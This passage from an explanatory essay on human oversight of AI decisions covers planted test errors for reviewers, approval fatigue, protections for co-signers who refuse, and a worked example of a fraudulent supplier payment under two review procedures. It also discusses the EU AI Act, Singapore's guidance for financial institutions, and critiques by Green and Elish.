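An organisation can insert known errors into the work and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors *canaries* and suggest that a missed one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. An error counts as caught only if a reviewer notices it and speaks up, and the practice may improve both. If reviewers look harder because they keep finding errors, that is a problem in an experiment but useful in a finance department. If one real decision in 1,000 is wrong and the company plants one error per 100 decisions, reviewers meet about 11 errors per 1,000 decisions instead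 of one.

The errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes.

A company can plant anonymous wrong invoices to test whether co-signers are paying attention, but this doesn't test whether they would oppose the chief executive. To test that, the company could put the chief executive's name on some of the planted invoices, with the chief executive's agreement. If co-signers catch 80 percent of the anonymous errors and 50 percent of those carrying the chief executive's name, the 30-point difference is a measure of the company's authority gradient.

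Planted errors take up review time, and the company must catch any that reviewers miss before money is transferred. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planting errors is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the results in appraisals, and that people may adjust their work to score well.

### Fewer approvals and safer refusals

People who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or hurried. Limiting approvals per hour helps reviewers notice problems, but neither work gives evidence for a particular limit.

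A company could base each reviewer's hourly limit on the time a proper check takes. If a check takes six minutes, one person can do ten an hour, so 80 requests an hour need eight reviewers. Without more reviewers or fewer requests, the limit creates a queue, and pressure to clear it makes reviewers rush again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people can't approve every action in an agent's long chain of work, and recommends placing approvals according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

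Protecting people who refuse to sign off makes it easier for them to voice concerns. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should give an approval they benefit from, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. For a senior principal's decisions, this means the principal should not set the co-signer's pay, write their appraisal or choose their replacement.

The principal also shouldn't be able to look for a more agreeable co-signer. If the principal can try three co-signers who judge independently, and each would refuse a bad payment 80 percent of the time, all three will refuse it only 51 percent of the time. A company can prevent this by attaching the first refusal to the request.

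The evidence for protecting co-signers who refuse is indirect. The Honolulu first officer's chief pilot threatened his job, and Hofling's nurses expected trouble from doctors if they refused. Such protection can shelter obstructive or lazy co-signers, so it should cover only refusals that give a checkable reason, even if the reason turns out to be mistaken.

### One payment under two procedures

In this invented example, a company's AI system proposes paying a supplier $2 million today. A fraudster has sent a false notice of new bank details, and the system has accepted it. The chief executive favours the payment because it will close a deal, and the finance director must co-sign it.

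| Step | Plain approve button | Commit-first review with a no-blame stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She reads a fluent summary that calls the payment "consistent with the contract". | She opens the contract and invoice first, and records the payee, amount and account number. |
| Trust her doubt | She sees that the account is new but assumes that the system has checked it. | Her recorded account number differs from the system's, and she can see both. |
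| Voice it | She would have to tell the chief executive that the deal may be late. | The software holds the payment and gives the reason as "account unconfirmed". |
| Be heeded | The chief executive says that the supplier is reliable, and she signs. | Only a call to the supplier, on the number in the contract, can release the payment. |

Suppose the four steps succeed 50, 70, 60 and 80 percent of the time under the plain button. The check then stops the fraud about 17 percent of the time. If commit-first review and the stop raise those rates to 80, 90, 95 and 95 percent, the check stops the fraud about 65 percent of the time. These numbers are guesses, but they show how moderate improvements at every step multiply.

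If a day's delay costs $5,000, then under the stopping threshold the finance director should hold the payment when she puts the chance of fraud above about 0.25 percent, even if she doesn't believe that the payment is fraudulent.

The better procedure can still fail. It hides the AI's recommendation from the co-signer, but she may already know what the chief executive wants. The company should send her the documents before the chief executive discusses the payment with her, or use a co-signer who doesn't know what the chief executive wants. If her copy of the contract comes from a file that the fraudster has altered, she will confirm the wrong account even if she checks carefully. She needs the signed original or some other source that the AI system did not supply.

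### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse an output and to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, because when Skitka taught students about the bias and told them that they must check, they followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events.

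*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not just be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who clicks "approve" without real judgement does not provide the effective oversight the Article requires. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. Neither Article prescribes commit-first review or planted errors.

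Article 14's closest equivalent to a co-signature is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Users may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Article doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer. The two-person requirement also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though these are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

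None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list ordinary supplier payments, so the finance director's company would have to write its own rules.

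Singapore's guidance is closer to her situation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, urges financial institutions to match their AI controls to their risk exposure and use of AI. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework explains in more detail how institutions can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them for human review. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes both in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He suggests that a large transfer to a new counterparty may need human judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not. He also wants banks to collect evidence on which reviews catch real problems and which only add delay.

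### The case against relying on a human signature

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they rely on it.

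Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis and add that overseeing AI can weaken the skills it depends on. But they want human oversight, because developers can't list every way an agent might fail before release, and some of its actions can't be undone. They argue that breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors keep working even when a reviewer's judgement has declined. Commit-first review could also help preserve skills, because the co-signer keeps practising the task.

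Green's objection is very strong against a rule that only requires a human signature. It is weaker if the company plants errors and measures how many its co-signers catch, because that is close to the evidence he asks for. But if the co-signers miss most of the errors, the company can't go on citing their signatures as a safeguard.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish makes a different criticism in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The finance director with the plain button is in this position because her name is on the approval, even though the AI accepted the false notice and the chief executive pressed for payment.

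Defenders of human oversight often value it because somebody can be held responsible. Berger and colleagues, for example, note that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way an algorithm can't. That doesn't answer Elish, since holding someone accountable is fair only if they had the time, information and authority to refuse. A record of what the co-signer saw, how long she had and who pressured her would help investigators assign blame more fairly. It could also count against her if it shows that she had the right answer and gave it up.

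Human review is also expensive. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Reviewing only a tenth as many cases would cut those running costs by roughly two-thirds, so managers will always have a reason to cut reviews. Pan argues that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. Checking a $2 million payment is worth half an hour of a finance director's time, but few banks could spare that long for a question about a card fee.
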